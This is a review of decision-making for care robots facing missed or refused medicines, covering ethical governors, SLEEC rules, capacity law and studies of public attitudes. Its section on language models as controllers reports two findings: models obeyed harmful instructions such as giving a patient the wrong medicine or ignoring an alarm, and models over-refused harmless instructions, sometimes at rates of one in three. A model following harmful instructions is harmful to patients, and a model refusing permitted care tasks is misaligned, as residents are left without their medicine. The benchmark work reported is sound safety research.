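| Physically restrain the resident | −1 |

The wellbeing score comes from a gamma distribution, a lopsided bell curve that here starts at −1:

*g*(*x*) = ((*x* + 1)/β)^(α−1) · e^(−(*x*+1)/β) / (β Γ(α))

Its shape depends on the medicine's impact ε, which is 1 for a painkiller, 2 for blood-pressure medicine and 3 for insulin. Its spread depends on the number of missed doses *d*:

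α = 1.325ε² − 9.475ε + 18.15

β(*d*) = e^(−2.65 − *d*/2) + 0.01

The governor uses the *x* at the curve's peak, which is −1 + (α − 1)β. To score recording, it counts the current dose as missed and so uses β(*d* + 1). The wellbeing score for alerting a carer is the same number without its minus sign.

For a first missed dose, *d* is 0 and β(1) is about 0.053. For a painkiller α is 10, so the peak is at −1 + 9 × 0.053, or about −0.52. The three medicines compare as follows:

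| Medicine | α | Wellbeing if the robot records | Wellbeing if it alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painkiller | 10 | −0.52 | +0.52 |
| Blood-pressure medicine | 4.5 | −0.82 | +0.82 |
| Insulin | 1.65 | −0.97 | +0.97 |

The autonomy scores are +0.5 for recording and −0.7 for alerting, whatever the medicine. The software searches for the peak in steps of 0.05, so its figures differ slightly from these. If the resident has already missed two doses of the painkiller, the score for recording another missed dose drops to about −0.77.

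#### When the robot may break a rule

Recording a missed dose without reporting it breaks the governor's reporting rule. The robot may still do it if the practitioner's verdict supports it and three conditions are met. The value behind the verdict must score at least (10 − *C*)/10, and the other value must score at least (*C* − 10)/10, where each *C* is a character setting that the formulas imply runs from 0 to 10. The estimated risk must be at most (e^(*R*/4.17) − 1)/10, where *R* is the robot's willingness to take risks.

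Suppose the practitioner favours recording the missed painkiller out of respect for autonomy. The autonomy score of 0.5 passes if the robot's autonomy setting is at least 5, and the wellbeing score of −0.52 passes if its wellbeing setting is at most about 4.8. For insulin, the wellbeing setting would have to be below about 0.4, so all but the lowest wellbeing settings would stop the robot from only recording the missed dose.

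The governor can also reject an action that the rules allow. If the practitioner opposes the action, the governor rejects it when the value behind that verdict scores below (*C* − 10)/10, or when the risk is too high. If neither applies, the robot may go ahead despite the practitioner's objection.

Two details in Ramanayake and Nallur's published formulas need checking against their public code. They write that each follow-up earns a fixed wellbeing bonus, but the formula adds 0.5 to an action called "remind" and nothing to "follow up". Their risk formula takes the largest value of *g*(*x*) · *x*. Harms are negative on this scale, so the formula measures danger only if the code reverses the sign.

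#### What the simulated robots did

Ramanayake and Nallur gave four robots different characters and ran each through six cases. The table describes the characters in words, because the paper shows their settings only in a chart without numbers.

| Medicine and doses already missed | High autonomy, very low risk | High autonomy, high risk | Moderate on all three | High wellbeing, high risk | Practitioner's opinion |
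|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painkiller, 0 | Keeps reminding | Two follow-ups, then records | Two follow-ups, then records | One follow-up, then alerts | One follow-up, then record |
| Blood pressure, 0 | Two follow-ups, then alerts | Two follow-ups, then alerts | Two follow-ups, then alerts | Alerts at once | One follow-up, then alert |
| Insulin, 0 | Alerts at once | Alerts at once | Alerts at once | Alerts at once | Alert at once |
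| Painkiller, 2 | Keeps reminding | One follow-up, then records | Keeps reminding | Alerts at once | One follow-up, then record |
| Blood pressure, 2 | Alerts at once | Alerts at once | Alerts at once | Alerts at once | Alert at once |
| Insulin, 2 | Alerts at once | Alerts at once | Alerts at once | Alerts at once | Alert at once |

When a missed dose was dangerous, all four robots called a carer immediately despite their different characters, which is the most reassuring result in the paper. In the other three cases, only one of the 12 runs matched the practitioner's opinion exactly. Adjustable characters are meant to produce some departures from that opinion, but endless reminding is an odd result for a robot that prioritises autonomy. The robot was also cautious, and it kept reminding because it rated recording as too risky. Ramanayake and Nallur concede that this behaviour isn't ideal.

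The formulas also did not always determine what the robot did. When the resident first failed to take the painkiller, three of the four governors ranked following up, recording and alerting equally, and the robot followed up because of how it breaks ties.

Two ethicists rated each robot in each case from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (highly acceptable). The 48 ratings average 4.1. The only one below 3 is a 2 for the moderate robot, in a case where it kept reminding a resident who had already missed two doses of a painkiller. The cautious robot did the same in that case, and both ethicists gave it a 3.

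The difference probably arose because the ethicists had to take each robot's character into account. Their ratings therefore partly measure whether a robot acted in character, which is unlikely to matter to a resident who is being reminded for the fifth time. For example, when a resident missed two doses of blood-pressure medicine, one ethicist gave both high-autonomy robots a 3 for alerting at once, reasoning that robots with such extreme characters should have favoured autonomy even against the practitioner's opinion.

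#### Who sets the numbers?

The paper doesn't derive the fixed scores from any data, though they strongly affect the robot's choice. Suppose the practitioner opposes alerting on grounds of autonomy. With a score of −0.7 for alerting, any robot with an autonomy setting above 3 will reject it. If the score were −0.3, the setting would have to be above 7. Changing that one constant would change what many of the robots do, even if the home's settings stayed the same.

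Recording earns +0.5 for autonomy on the assumption that the resident meant to miss the dose. If she forgot or was confused, leaving her alone doesn't support her autonomy. The simulation also assumes that the robot can tell accurately whether she took the medicine, which real sensors often can't. The simulation treats a painkiller as a low-impact medicine, but for someone with severe arthritis or near the end of life, it may matter more than the blood-pressure tablet. A home could enter a higher impact for that resident's painkiller, but somebody would have to know that she needs it.

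Asking more people would help, but they wouldn't all want the robot to behave the same way. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) asked several groups how a robot should respond when a resident refuses to attend a therapy session. All the groups agreed that the resident's decision should take priority over the wish to care for her. Every group except the residents also wanted the robot to try to motivate her before accepting the refusal. A governor tuned by staff would therefore probably put more pressure on residents than one tuned by residents. These answers don't settle whether a robot should ever overrule a refusal of medicine.

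Ramanayake and Nallur tested their system in a simulation without real residents, using stored opinions from a single practitioner. They describe the system as deliberately simplified and not intended for real-world use. The simulation demonstrates that a home could adjust a robot without rewriting its rules, but it provides no evidence that residents would be safer or happier with one.

### Language models as decision-makers

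A resident might answer a reminder with "not now, yesterday's made me sick." The methods above can make little use of that reply unless somebody has already turned it into a rule or a score. A language model can interpret it directly, which is its main attraction.

Developers can limit the model to a fixed list of actions. *Multimodal-Language-Model-Driven Interaction and Companionship for Service Robots in Elderly-Care Facilities* (2026) describes a robot whose language model receives the person's request, the robot's operating mode and a map of the building. The model must choose one action from the list, which ordinary software then carries out. This stops the model from generating dangerous movements. But if the list includes both "record" and "call a carer", the restriction doesn't help the model choose between them.

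#### Obeying harmful instructions

In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) tested 72 language models as controllers of a simulated robot in a patient's room. They gave each model 270 harmful instructions, such as giving patient A the medicine labelled for patient B, or ignoring an emergency alarm. Another language model judged whether each response violated the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics. On average, the models violated these principles in 54.4% of their responses.

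Results varied widely between individual models, from 6.3% to 98.1%. The median was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic's Claude models did best as a family, with a mean of 13.5%. Extra medical training did not significantly improve results overall. Models were worse at refusing plausible-sounding instructions, such as adjusting a device or delaying an emergency response, than at refusing openly destructive ones. This is worrying for medicines, where a harmful instruction can sound like an ordinary change of plan.

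Nakao and Takemoto also gave the models 270 harmless versions of the instructions, because a robot that refuses everything would otherwise look perfectly safe. The models wrongly refused 11.9% of these on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%. In a care home, such a refusal could leave a resident without her medicine.

Reminding the models to be responsible reduced the average violation rate among the 17 worst models only from 90.1% to 84.6%. With the reminder, one small medical model refused 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7.0%.

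Newer models tended to be safer, and the test includes none released after April 2026, so the best current models may well do better. Most of the models also ran with extended reasoning switched off. A bigger limitation for the medication dilemma is that the test measures whether a model refuses an obviously wrong instruction, while the dilemma involves no wrong instruction and all three options are defensible.

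#### Judging an older person's medicines

Medication reviews come closer to that kind of judgement, although they concern advice on treatment rather than a single missed dose. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, reviewed the coded health records of 277 adults in north-west England, and a clinician assessed its findings. The model flagged all 206 patients who had a medication problem and cleared 59 of the 71 who didn't. But its full answer, including what was wrong and what to do about it, was correct for only 130 patients (46.9%).

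Normand and colleagues counted 178 failures, of which 86% came from poor judgement of the patient's situation or of how care works in practice, rather than from a lack of medical knowledge. In one case, the model recommended that a frail 80-year-old woman with heart failure and kidney disease restart all four kinds of heart medicine she had stopped nine months earlier. The clinician considered this inappropriate for someone in her condition. For a 76-year-old woman with cognitive impairment, the model correctly identified a problem with amitriptyline but advised stopping it immediately instead of tapering the dose.

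The model did worse with patients who, like many care home residents, were older or took more medicines. Its average score was 0.83 out of 1 for patients on up to four medicines, compared with 0.65 for those on 15 or more. The clinician judged that about 92% of the failures would have caused no harm or only mild harm if someone had followed the advice. One failure could have caused severe harm.

The comparison was partly unfair to the model, which had no free-text notes and so often lacked information about what a patient wanted from treatment. A care robot might also lack this information about a resident. However, the clinician saw the model's answers before judging each case and may have been swayed by them, which would have favoured the model.

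The model was also inconsistent when Normand and colleagues ran it ten times on each patient's record. When it had initially found nothing wrong, it found nothing wrong again only 62.9% of the time. A robot this inconsistent might do nothing about a missed dose one day and call the resident's daughter about an identical one the next. The timer and Ramanayake and Nallur's governor at least produce the same output from the same inputs.

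Language models may be better suited to narrower tasks. In *RxReduce*, Michaels, Evans and colleagues (2026) built a tool that recommends whether to continue, reduce or stop proton pump inhibitors, a class of stomach medicine. It achieved an F1 score of 0.84, where 1 would mean no missed cases and no false positives. The researchers present it as a proof of concept.

Software that advises clinicians has already changed prescribing in care homes. In *Electronic Decision Support for Deprescribing in Older Adults Living in Long-Term Care*, a trial with 725 residents of five Canadian homes, clinicians doing their usual medication reviews used electronic reports on medicines that a resident might be able to stop. Deprescribing (stopping or reducing medicines) rose by 23.7%. But taking fewer medicines doesn't necessarily make residents healthier, and *Appropriateness over Numbers*, a review of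 medication reviews for older adults, concludes that large-scale decision support has not by itself improved hard outcomes.

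## How are rules from carers and ethicists turned into robot behaviour?

A nurse would struggle to check the scores and stored opinions inside Ramanayake and Nallur's governor. SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules are an attempt to write a robot's instructions so that a nurse could read and correct them. Each rule follows the pattern "when this, then that, unless". Software can check a set of these rules for contradictions and then run them on a robot.

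### From a principle to something a robot can detect

Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, introduced SLEEC rules using the example of a robot that helps people get dressed. Their procedure needs a group of people that includes users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and engineers. It works roughly like this:

1. The group agrees on the principles that matter for this robot, such as autonomy and privacy.
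2. For each principle it picks a proxy, something concrete that can stand in for the principle. The user's assent is a proxy for autonomy.
3. It matches each proxy to something the robot can sense or do. Assent, for instance, needs speech recognition or a touchscreen.
4. It writes a simple rule, looks for ways in which following the rule could do harm, and adds exceptions until nobody has a new concern.

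The dressing robot starts with a rule to open the curtains whenever the user asks. This respects her autonomy, but she may be undressed, so the group adds an exception. If she is undressed, the robot refuses and explains why. A further exception has the robot open the curtains anyway if she is highly distressed. If the robot can't detect distress, the engineers must either add a way to detect it or tell the group to drop that exception.

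*Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* (Townsend, Parnell and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a resident who refuses a medicine. It reduces the conflict between respecting her autonomy and preventing harm to three facts the robot can look up: whether the medicine is critical, how urgent it is, and how often she has refused. If she refuses a critical and urgent medicine, such as an inhaler, the robot gives it and calls support within a minute. For a critical but less urgent medicine, such as an antibiotic, there is a two-hour period. If she refuses a vitamin tablet, the robot leaves her alone and counts the refusal. When the count reaches ten, the robot calls support and resets the count.

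This example is hypothetical, and health professionals, carers and patients have not yet contributed to it. One question for them is how a robot would give an inhaler to a resident who has just refused it, since residents with capacity have the right to refuse.

The example also shows how a rule can change when it is coded. In the written version, the robot waits two hours before acting if the urgency is moderate or low, but in the coded version it acts at any time within two hours, and only if the urgency is low. A moderately urgent antibiotic would therefore get the one-minute response meant for an inhaler, which a nurse who had approved the written rule would not have approved.

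### Which "unless" applies?

In everyday English, "unless" is vague. "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" leaves open the possibility that she joins remotely from Rome. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, use this example to explain why SLEEC rules add "in which case" after each "unless". They then translate the rules into logic. Take a rule with a trigger *C*₀, a normal response *O*₀, and two exceptions with conditions *C*₁ and *C*₂ and responses *O*₁ and *O*₂:

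- If *C*₀ is true and *C*₁ is false, the robot does *O*₀.
- If *C*₀ and *C*₁ are true and *C*₂ is false, it does *O*₁.
- If all three are true, it does *O*₂.

The last exception takes priority because each exception corrects what the robot would otherwise have done. If the exception about being undressed took priority over the one about distress, the robot would never act on the exception about distress, and there would be no point in writing it.

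De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, use this logic in nine rules for a humanoid robot that supports people with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre. Their rule for training sessions works like this:

- When the patient isn't exercising, show her the next exercise after a minute's rest,
- unless she did too few repetitions, in which case encourage her,
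- unless the robot has already encouraged her, in which case ask her on the screen how she wants to continue,
- unless exercising has caused a physical problem, in which case suspend the session, tell her so and alert a nurse.

Suppose the plan is ten repetitions.

| Situation | Too few repetitions? | Already encouraged? | Physical problem? | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She does all ten and rests | No | No | No | Shows the next exercise after a minute |
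| She stops after six | Yes | No | No | Encourages her |
| She stops again after encouragement because her knee hurts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Suspends the session and alerts a nurse |

Suppose she does all ten repetitions and then says her knee hurts. The first exception applies only if she does too few, so the software never checks the one about physical problems. The robot waits a minute and shows her the next exercise.

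De Sanctis and colleagues put the physical check last so that the robot can distinguish a lack of motivation from an injury and doesn't interrupt sessions needlessly. They say that severe physical problems belong in the robot's main program, outside these rules. That is defensible, but most nurses would expect a painful knee to stop the session however many repetitions the patient had done.

The same logic could do more harm at mealtimes. If a patient isn't ready to eat, the robot reminds her. The exceptions, in order, are that she is asleep, in REM sleep, or at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar). In the last case, the robot alerts a nurse. But under the published formula, that exception applies only if she is also in REM sleep, so a patient who is awake and at risk only gets a reminder to eat.

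Other researchers interpret "unless" differently. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) describe a rule language in which an exception can apply even if the earlier ones don't. A robot using that language would call the nurse about the knee. In *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems*, Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026) write that the last exception whose condition holds is the active one, but their formula also requires all the earlier conditions to hold. Anyone who approves a set of rules needs to know which convention the robot's software follows.

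### Finding rules that clash

ALMI is a prototype home-assistance robot, with an arm, for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. It helps the user cook a pasta dish and calls for help after a fall or in a fire. The developers chose these tasks with potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. Calinescu and colleagues use three of its rules to show how the checks work:

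| Rule | When | Then | Unless |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | It is mealtime | Tell the user within 10 minutes | The user is busy, in which case remind them later |
| R2 | The smoke alarm sounds | Call emergency support within 2 minutes | – |
| R3 | The user is on the floor | Call emergency support within 4 minutes | The user doesn't assent, in which case don't call for 4 minutes |

Each rule looks sensible. But suppose the user falls at noon and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds 30 seconds later. R2 requires a call by two and a half minutes past twelve, and R3 forbids one until four minutes past. (The paper's text gives the ban as three minutes, but the rules clash either way.)

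To find clashes between rules, software translates the rules into a notation for sequences of events, in which a "tock" marks one unit of time. A program called a model checker then searches the possible sequences for one in which the robot can't obey two rules at once. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) calls this a situational conflict, because it arises only in particular circumstances. People are bad at spotting these conflicts, especially when a lawyer wrote one rule and a nurse wrote the other.

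The software can't decide how to resolve the conflict. Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting R3's ban to one minute, which always leaves time for the fire call. But someone who refuses help would then be protected from an unwanted call for one minute instead of four, even when there is no fire. The group could instead keep the four minutes and lift the ban if the smoke alarm sounds. Calinescu and colleagues do describe the running robot as giving the smoke alarm priority, which would make the shorter ban unnecessary.

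Conflicts can also begin partway through a task. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a system that is monitoring a patient's vital signs outdoors when new consent settings take effect. One rule now forbids the monitoring and another still requires it, so the controller gets stuck.

#### Rules that add nothing, and rules that forbid too much

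If somebody added a fourth rule to ALMI, requiring a call to emergency support within five minutes of the smoke alarm sounding, it would be redundant because R2 already requires a call within two minutes. To detect this, the software looks for a sequence of events in which the robot breaks the new rule while obeying all the others. If there isn't one, the new rule is redundant. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) ranks redundancy as the least severe fault. Redundancy still makes rules harder to maintain, since someone may later change one rule and forget the other.

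R3 has a worse fault, unrelated to fire. An unconscious person can't assent, so the robot would treat her silence as a refusal and not call for help. Comparing rules in pairs wouldn't reveal this, because R3 causes the problem on its own. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes a tool that checks the whole set of rules together. Users can also list things the robot must remain able to do, and the tool reports any that the rules make impossible. It would catch the fault in R3 this way only if someone had thought to list getting help for an unresponsive person.

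The revised R3 applies the ban only if the user is responsive and doesn't assent. ALMI therefore needs a new ability to ask "Are you okay?" and recognise whether the user responds.

Model checkers can also test a robot's design against its rules. In Calinescu and colleagues' example, engineers mistakenly design the robot to finish its current task before it deals with an emergency. The checker produces a sequence in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients. The robot takes three minutes to abandon the errand and another two to call for help, which breaks R3's four-minute limit. The output is a string of event names and tocks that few carers could follow. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) presents software that uses a language model to explain such results.

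### Running the rules on a robot

Consistent rules still have to control the machine. De Sanctis and colleagues do this with runtime enforcement, meaning software that watches a robot while it works and corrects behaviour that breaks its rules. Whenever conditions change, the software goes through three steps:

1. It converts sensor readings into yes-or-no conditions. A room at 26°C or above, for example, counts as too warm.
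2. It evaluates the rules against those conditions and selects the actions they require.
3. It turns those actions into tasks for the robot, which override whatever the robot had planned.

De Sanctis and colleagues tested the nine rules with 750 random combinations of conditions, and the software selected the correct action every time. The average delay was 76.1 milliseconds and the longest was 104, too short for a patient to notice. Evaluating the rules accounted for less than 2 milliseconds of the delay. In further tests with made-up rules, evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses (basic rules or exceptions). Those tests used up to 1,200 clauses, and the rehabilitation robot has 23, so speed is unlikely to be a problem.

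The tests show that the software follows its rules correctly, but not that the sensors are accurate. A program simulated the robot's perception and supplied the conditions directly, so no camera had to count repetitions and no smartwatch had to detect low blood sugar. If a camera misses a fall, the robot won't apply R3, even if the software is working correctly.

The tests also don't show that the rules are right, because De Sanctis and colleagues worked out the expected answers using the same logic that the robot follows. If the robot showed another exercise to the patient who had finished her repetitions with a painful knee, it would pass the test.

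Four experts reviewed the rules in interviews, and their comments improved them. One expert's suggestion led to a new rule for patients who complain of being tired, and others reworked the rule about closing the door for privacy when the room is too warm. But all four were computing researchers who had published on SLEEC methods, not nurses, physiotherapists or patients. A diabetes nurse might well have asked why a patient who is awake and at risk of hypoglycaemia gets only a reminder.

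De Sanctis and colleagues also ran the training rule on ARI, a real humanoid robot, which displayed exercises and asked the user how to continue. This version doesn't yet handle time limits, such as the minute's rest. The demonstration covered one rule, so it gives little evidence of how the full set would work with patients.

### Situations nobody foresaw

Suppose a patient stops exercising because she has just had bad news from home. The training rule has the robot encourage her and then ask on a screen how she wants to continue. A human carer would put the exercises aside. The group could add an exception for bad news, but there will always be other cases nobody thought of.

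The people who develop SLEEC rules accept that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance, a view that Calinescu and colleagues attribute to Alan Turing. Townsend and colleagues argued in 2022 that a rule listing all its exceptions would be impossibly long and unusable. Gaps in the rules matter because enforcement software acts only when a rule applies, so it does nothing when something happens that nobody foresaw. De Sanctis and colleagues' system treats the robot's behaviour as ethical whenever no rule is triggered, which they acknowledge is valid only if the rules are complete.

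Yes-or-no conditions can be too crude even in situations that people foresaw. Distress comes in degrees, and people disagree about what counts as being dressed. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) proposes scores between 0 and 1 instead. In its example, a user gives tops a score of 0.4 and trousers or skirts 0.5, and sets the threshold for being dressed at 0.8. A T-shirt and trousers add up to 0.9, so she counts as dressed, but a sock and a hat reach only 0.23.

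This lets each user define "dressed" for herself, which is an improvement. Distress is harder to define. Assadi and Inverardi would estimate it from age, blood pressure, body temperature and heart rate. In their example, a 40-year-old's heart rate counts as high only above 180 beats per minute, which someone upset in an armchair would rarely reach. The robot still has to either open the curtains or leave them closed, so somebody has to choose the threshold between the two.

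The main reply to the objection is that people can revise the rules while the robot is in service. The rules are in separate software, so people can change them without rebuilding or retraining the robot. De Sanctis and colleagues' system can load a new set while the robot is running. After the case of the patient who had bad news, the centre could add an exception that lets a nurse pause the encouragement for the day.

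This works well when mistakes are mild and easy to notice. It works less well when a mistake does serious harm the first time, or when nobody notices it, as could happen with the patient at risk of hypoglycaemia. Each revision can also introduce new conflicts, so the whole set of rules needs checking again. Calinescu and colleagues say it is still an unsolved problem how to adapt a robot to new rules in service while keeping the guarantees from earlier checks. They also say that a project should be cancelled if the group can't agree on the rules, or if the robot can't be given the abilities the rules require, and they count that as a positive outcome.

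## How much may a robot decide without the resident's agreement?

Townsend and colleagues wrote hypothetical rules under which a robot gives an inhaler to a resident who has just refused it. A human carer in England who did that could be breaking the law, depending on whether the resident could make the decision herself. A dispenser can't detect whether a dose is untouched because a resident with mental capacity refused it, a resident with dementia didn't understand what it was, or someone forgot it.

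### What a human carer must do

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires carers to assume that a resident has capacity unless there is evidence that she doesn't, and to help her decide before concluding that she can't. An unwise decision isn't enough to show that she lacks capacity. She lacks it for a particular decision if an impairment of her mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, remember it for long enough to decide, weigh it up, or communicate her choice. So she may be able to decide about a vitamin tablet but not a blood thinner, or in the morning but not in the evening.

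If a resident with capacity refuses a medicine, the carer has to accept the refusal, even if the doctor considers the medicine vital, and can't hide it in the resident's food. (Compulsory psychiatric treatment has its own rules.) The carer can still ask why, explain what the medicine is for and offer it again later. The resident's reason may suggest an easy solution. For example, someone who can't swallow a large tablet may be happy to take a liquid.

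If there is real doubt about her capacity, somebody has to assess whether she can make this particular decision. If she lacks capacity, carers must act in her best interests, which may not mean giving her the medicine on the chart. They have to consider her past and present wishes and look for less restrictive options. They could try again in half an hour with a carer she likes, or ask the prescriber whether she still needs the medicine. Before they hide medicine in her food, they need the formal assessment and best interests meeting described earlier. A pharmacist takes part in that meeting because crushing a tablet or mixing it with food can change how the drug works.

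A resident who has forgotten her tablet usually needs only a reminder, and perhaps a check that it isn't too late to take it. Reminding her doesn't overrule her, because she wants the medicine. Forgetting is also poor evidence that she lacks capacity, since someone can forget her tablets every day and still, once reminded, understand what they are for and decide whether to take them.

A robot could ask the resident why she hasn't taken the dose, but "I don't want it" doesn't show whether she has understood and weighed up the consequences. It would help if staff entered the result of her last capacity assessment, but that result could soon be out of date, since an infection can leave an older person confused within a day or two.

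Locking the dose away protects the forgetful resident from taking two doses close together, but it takes a choice away from the resident who refused at eight because she felt sick and would have taken the tablet at ten. A human carer could have asked her whether she wanted to wait.

### Autonomy before safety

Sorell and Draper (2014) argue in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people* that a care robot's design should normally put the user's autonomy first, even ahead of her safety. By autonomy they mean being able to set one's own goals and choose how to pursue them. They developed this view for ACCOMPANY, a European project that adapted the Care-O-bot robot as a companion for frail older people living at home. Their framework also includes independence, enablement, privacy and social connectedness.

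One argument for letting residents decide starts from how people treat younger adults. A 45-year-old may eat badly or skip her tablets, and her family has no right to stop her just because they disapprove. An older person may be slower and more forgetful, but plenty of younger people are forgetful or can't walk well, and nobody concludes that they can't run their own lives. On this view, an older person should have the same freedom to make mistakes unless she is cognitively impaired. If she would rather be bruised for a week than use a walking frame, she should be able to switch off the robot's prompts about the frame.

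Sorell and Draper suggest that a sensor might tell the user, rather than a remote carer, about an untaken tablet. The user could then decide whether to take it. By contrast, some locking dispensers call a carer after a set number of reminders.

Sorell and Draper accept that a robot may override a user's autonomy when someone's life or physical wellbeing is at serious risk. If a user told a robot to drop her from a high balcony, they think it should refuse, because it normally couldn't tell whether she was competent to make such a request. There may also be times when it should report a fall against her wishes. But they want a high threshold for such exceptions. Many ordinary risks become more serious by the age of 90, so a very cautious robot would leave a user of that age few decisions of her own.

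A missed dose is hard to place on this scale. Skipping a vitamin tablet is clearly the resident's own choice, while skipping an insulin dose could be an emergency. Blood-pressure tablets are a harder case because missing one usually does little, but missing them for a year could contribute to a stroke, and there may be no particular day on which the risk becomes serious enough to act. Sorell and Draper's examples are mostly single events, such as falls, so they don't help much with harm that builds up slowly.

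The balcony example also doesn't show that a robot may give a resident medicine she has refused. A robot that refuses to drop someone is declining to help her do something, whereas giving her the medicine would be doing something to her. Even in an emergency, uncertainty about her capacity is a reason to call a person who can talk to her, but it doesn't justify the robot giving her the medicine.

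One objection to this framework is that it neglects carers. If a resident's choices lead to a stroke, her daughter may spend years looking after her. It could be fair to give the resident less freedom to take risks as she depends more on others, and to let the robot report more to them. Sorell and Draper aren't persuaded, and they put the burden of proof on carers who want a veto. Part of their reply is that ACCOMPANY's users have only moderate physical disabilities and almost no cognitive impairment, so heavy dependence doesn't arise. That works for their project, but it doesn't answer the objection for the many care home residents who are heavily dependent and have dementia.

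Draper and Sorell later tested the framework in international focus groups of older people and carers. According to *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, participants agreed that autonomy should come first, except when safety was at risk. That exception is quite large, because the framework's most distinctive claim is that autonomy normally comes before safety.

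### Persuading without deciding

The 2025 study *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* asked 23 people at one nursing home about a robot that would remind residents of therapy sessions and take them there. All the groups would let a resident refuse, but all except the residents wanted the robot to encourage her first. One relative said the robot "should motivate but not decide". The groups differed more on what else the robot should do.

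| Group | What else they wanted |
|---|---|
| 5 residents | To choose which of the robot's services they use |
| 8 carers | To keep some residents from walking back alone, and to hear about problems |
| 5 therapists | To hear about refusals so that they can step in |
| 3 relatives | A polite robot with some authority |
| 2 bystanders | A robot that doesn't draw on stored personal details in conversation |

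(Not everyone in a group expressed each of these wishes.)

Carers put safety first when they talked about the walk back from therapy. One said that some residents can't assess the danger of returning to their rooms alone, and that for them "safety comes first". Sorell and Draper put autonomy first, but for people with capacity, so the two positions are largely about different people. They could agree about a resident who clearly has capacity or clearly can't judge the danger. The harder cases are residents in between, where it matters who decides which group a resident belongs to. Under the Mental Capacity Act, a carer's general impression that someone is confused isn't enough to show that they lack capacity.

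Persuasion can turn into pressure. One therapist said that staff always try to motivate residents at least twice, then judge whether another sentence or two might help. The therapist doubted that a robot could pick up on those nuances. A robot doesn't get tired or embarrassed, so it could keep asking every ten minutes until the resident gives in. A limit on repeated requests would be easy to program, and the robot could give a clear "no" more weight than silence. One carer warned against misusing health information to motivate residents. If a robot mentioned a resident's last fall every time she refused a tablet, she might well take her tablets more often, but largely out of fear.

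Therapists wanted the robot to tell them about refusals. Carers agreed that residents' conversations with the robot should be confidential, except for information about a resident's physical and psychological condition. Residents might not expect that exception. One resident said that her trust in the robot depended on it keeping their conversations confidential.

Whether a robot should report a refused medicine without the resident's agreement depends partly on who receives the report. Care home staff need to know about missed doses and, without a robot, would usually be in the room when a resident refused. A daughter in another city or the family doctor might not otherwise find out. Under NICE guidance, staff ask for the resident's agreement before telling the prescriber about continued refusals, and a robot that automatically sends every refusal to the doctor skips that step.

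These interviews show how carers and residents can want different things from the same robot, but only five residents took part. The decision was also about therapy, and missing one session usually does little harm. People who would let a resident skip therapy might not let them skip insulin.

### When a robot forces medicine on a patient

None of the medication robots described above can force someone to swallow a tablet. Psychologists have nevertheless studied what people would think of one that did. Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, in *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, interviewed care home residents and ran four experiments, and they give a total of 2,150 participants. (The recruitment figures for the experiments add up to slightly fewer.)

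In the experiments, each participant read a short story set in 2035. A patient in compulsory hospital treatment refuses a medicine. The chief physician has told the nurse, Lena, that the patient must take it, but Lena knows that it isn't absolutely necessary. Depending on the version, Lena is a human or a robot, and either forces the patient to take the medicine or disobeys the physician and respects the refusal. Participants then rated Lena's action on ten statements, such as that it was morally right or that it was inhumane. Their ratings gave a score from 1 (least acceptable) to 7 (most acceptable).

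| Participants analysed | What else varied in the story | How much lower the robot scored than the human for forcing |
|---|---|---|
| 135 library visitors in Espoo, Finland | Nothing | 0.97 points |
| 981 people online | Whether Lena was good at the job | 0.58 if competent, 0.68 if incompetent |
| 267 library visitors in Helsinki | Whether the patient was alive the next day | 0.56 if alive, 0.70 if dead |
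| 500 people online | Whether the doctor was a human or an AI | Lower with either doctor |

Readers consistently found forced medication less acceptable from a robot than from a human. When Lena respected the refusal, acceptability didn't differ consistently between robot and human. The gap for forcing isn't huge, but it appeared in two countries, both in person and online, and it didn't depend on readers thinking the robot was bad at its job.

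In the experiments described in the University of Helsinki's press release *Can robots have morals?*, people found a decision to force medication more acceptable from a human nurse than from a robot. The press release overstates this by saying that they accepted the human's decision, when overall they preferred nurses who respected the patient's wishes. The exception was the incompetent human nurse, whom they rated 0.35 points higher for obeying the doctor than for disobeying. They seem to have wanted a nurse with poor judgement to follow orders, but they didn't apply this reasoning to an incompetent robot.

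#### What care home residents said

Laakasuo and colleagues also read the forced-medication story to 30 residents of nine Finnish homes, aged 69 to 97. The most common reactions were aversion and fear, mainly because the patient had lost control over what happened to them. Many residents focused on this so much that they forgot the nurse was a robot. The reaction was slightly weaker among a few who needed the most care, who thought they would get used to anything. Their resignation is a reason to be careful about treating a lack of objections as consent.

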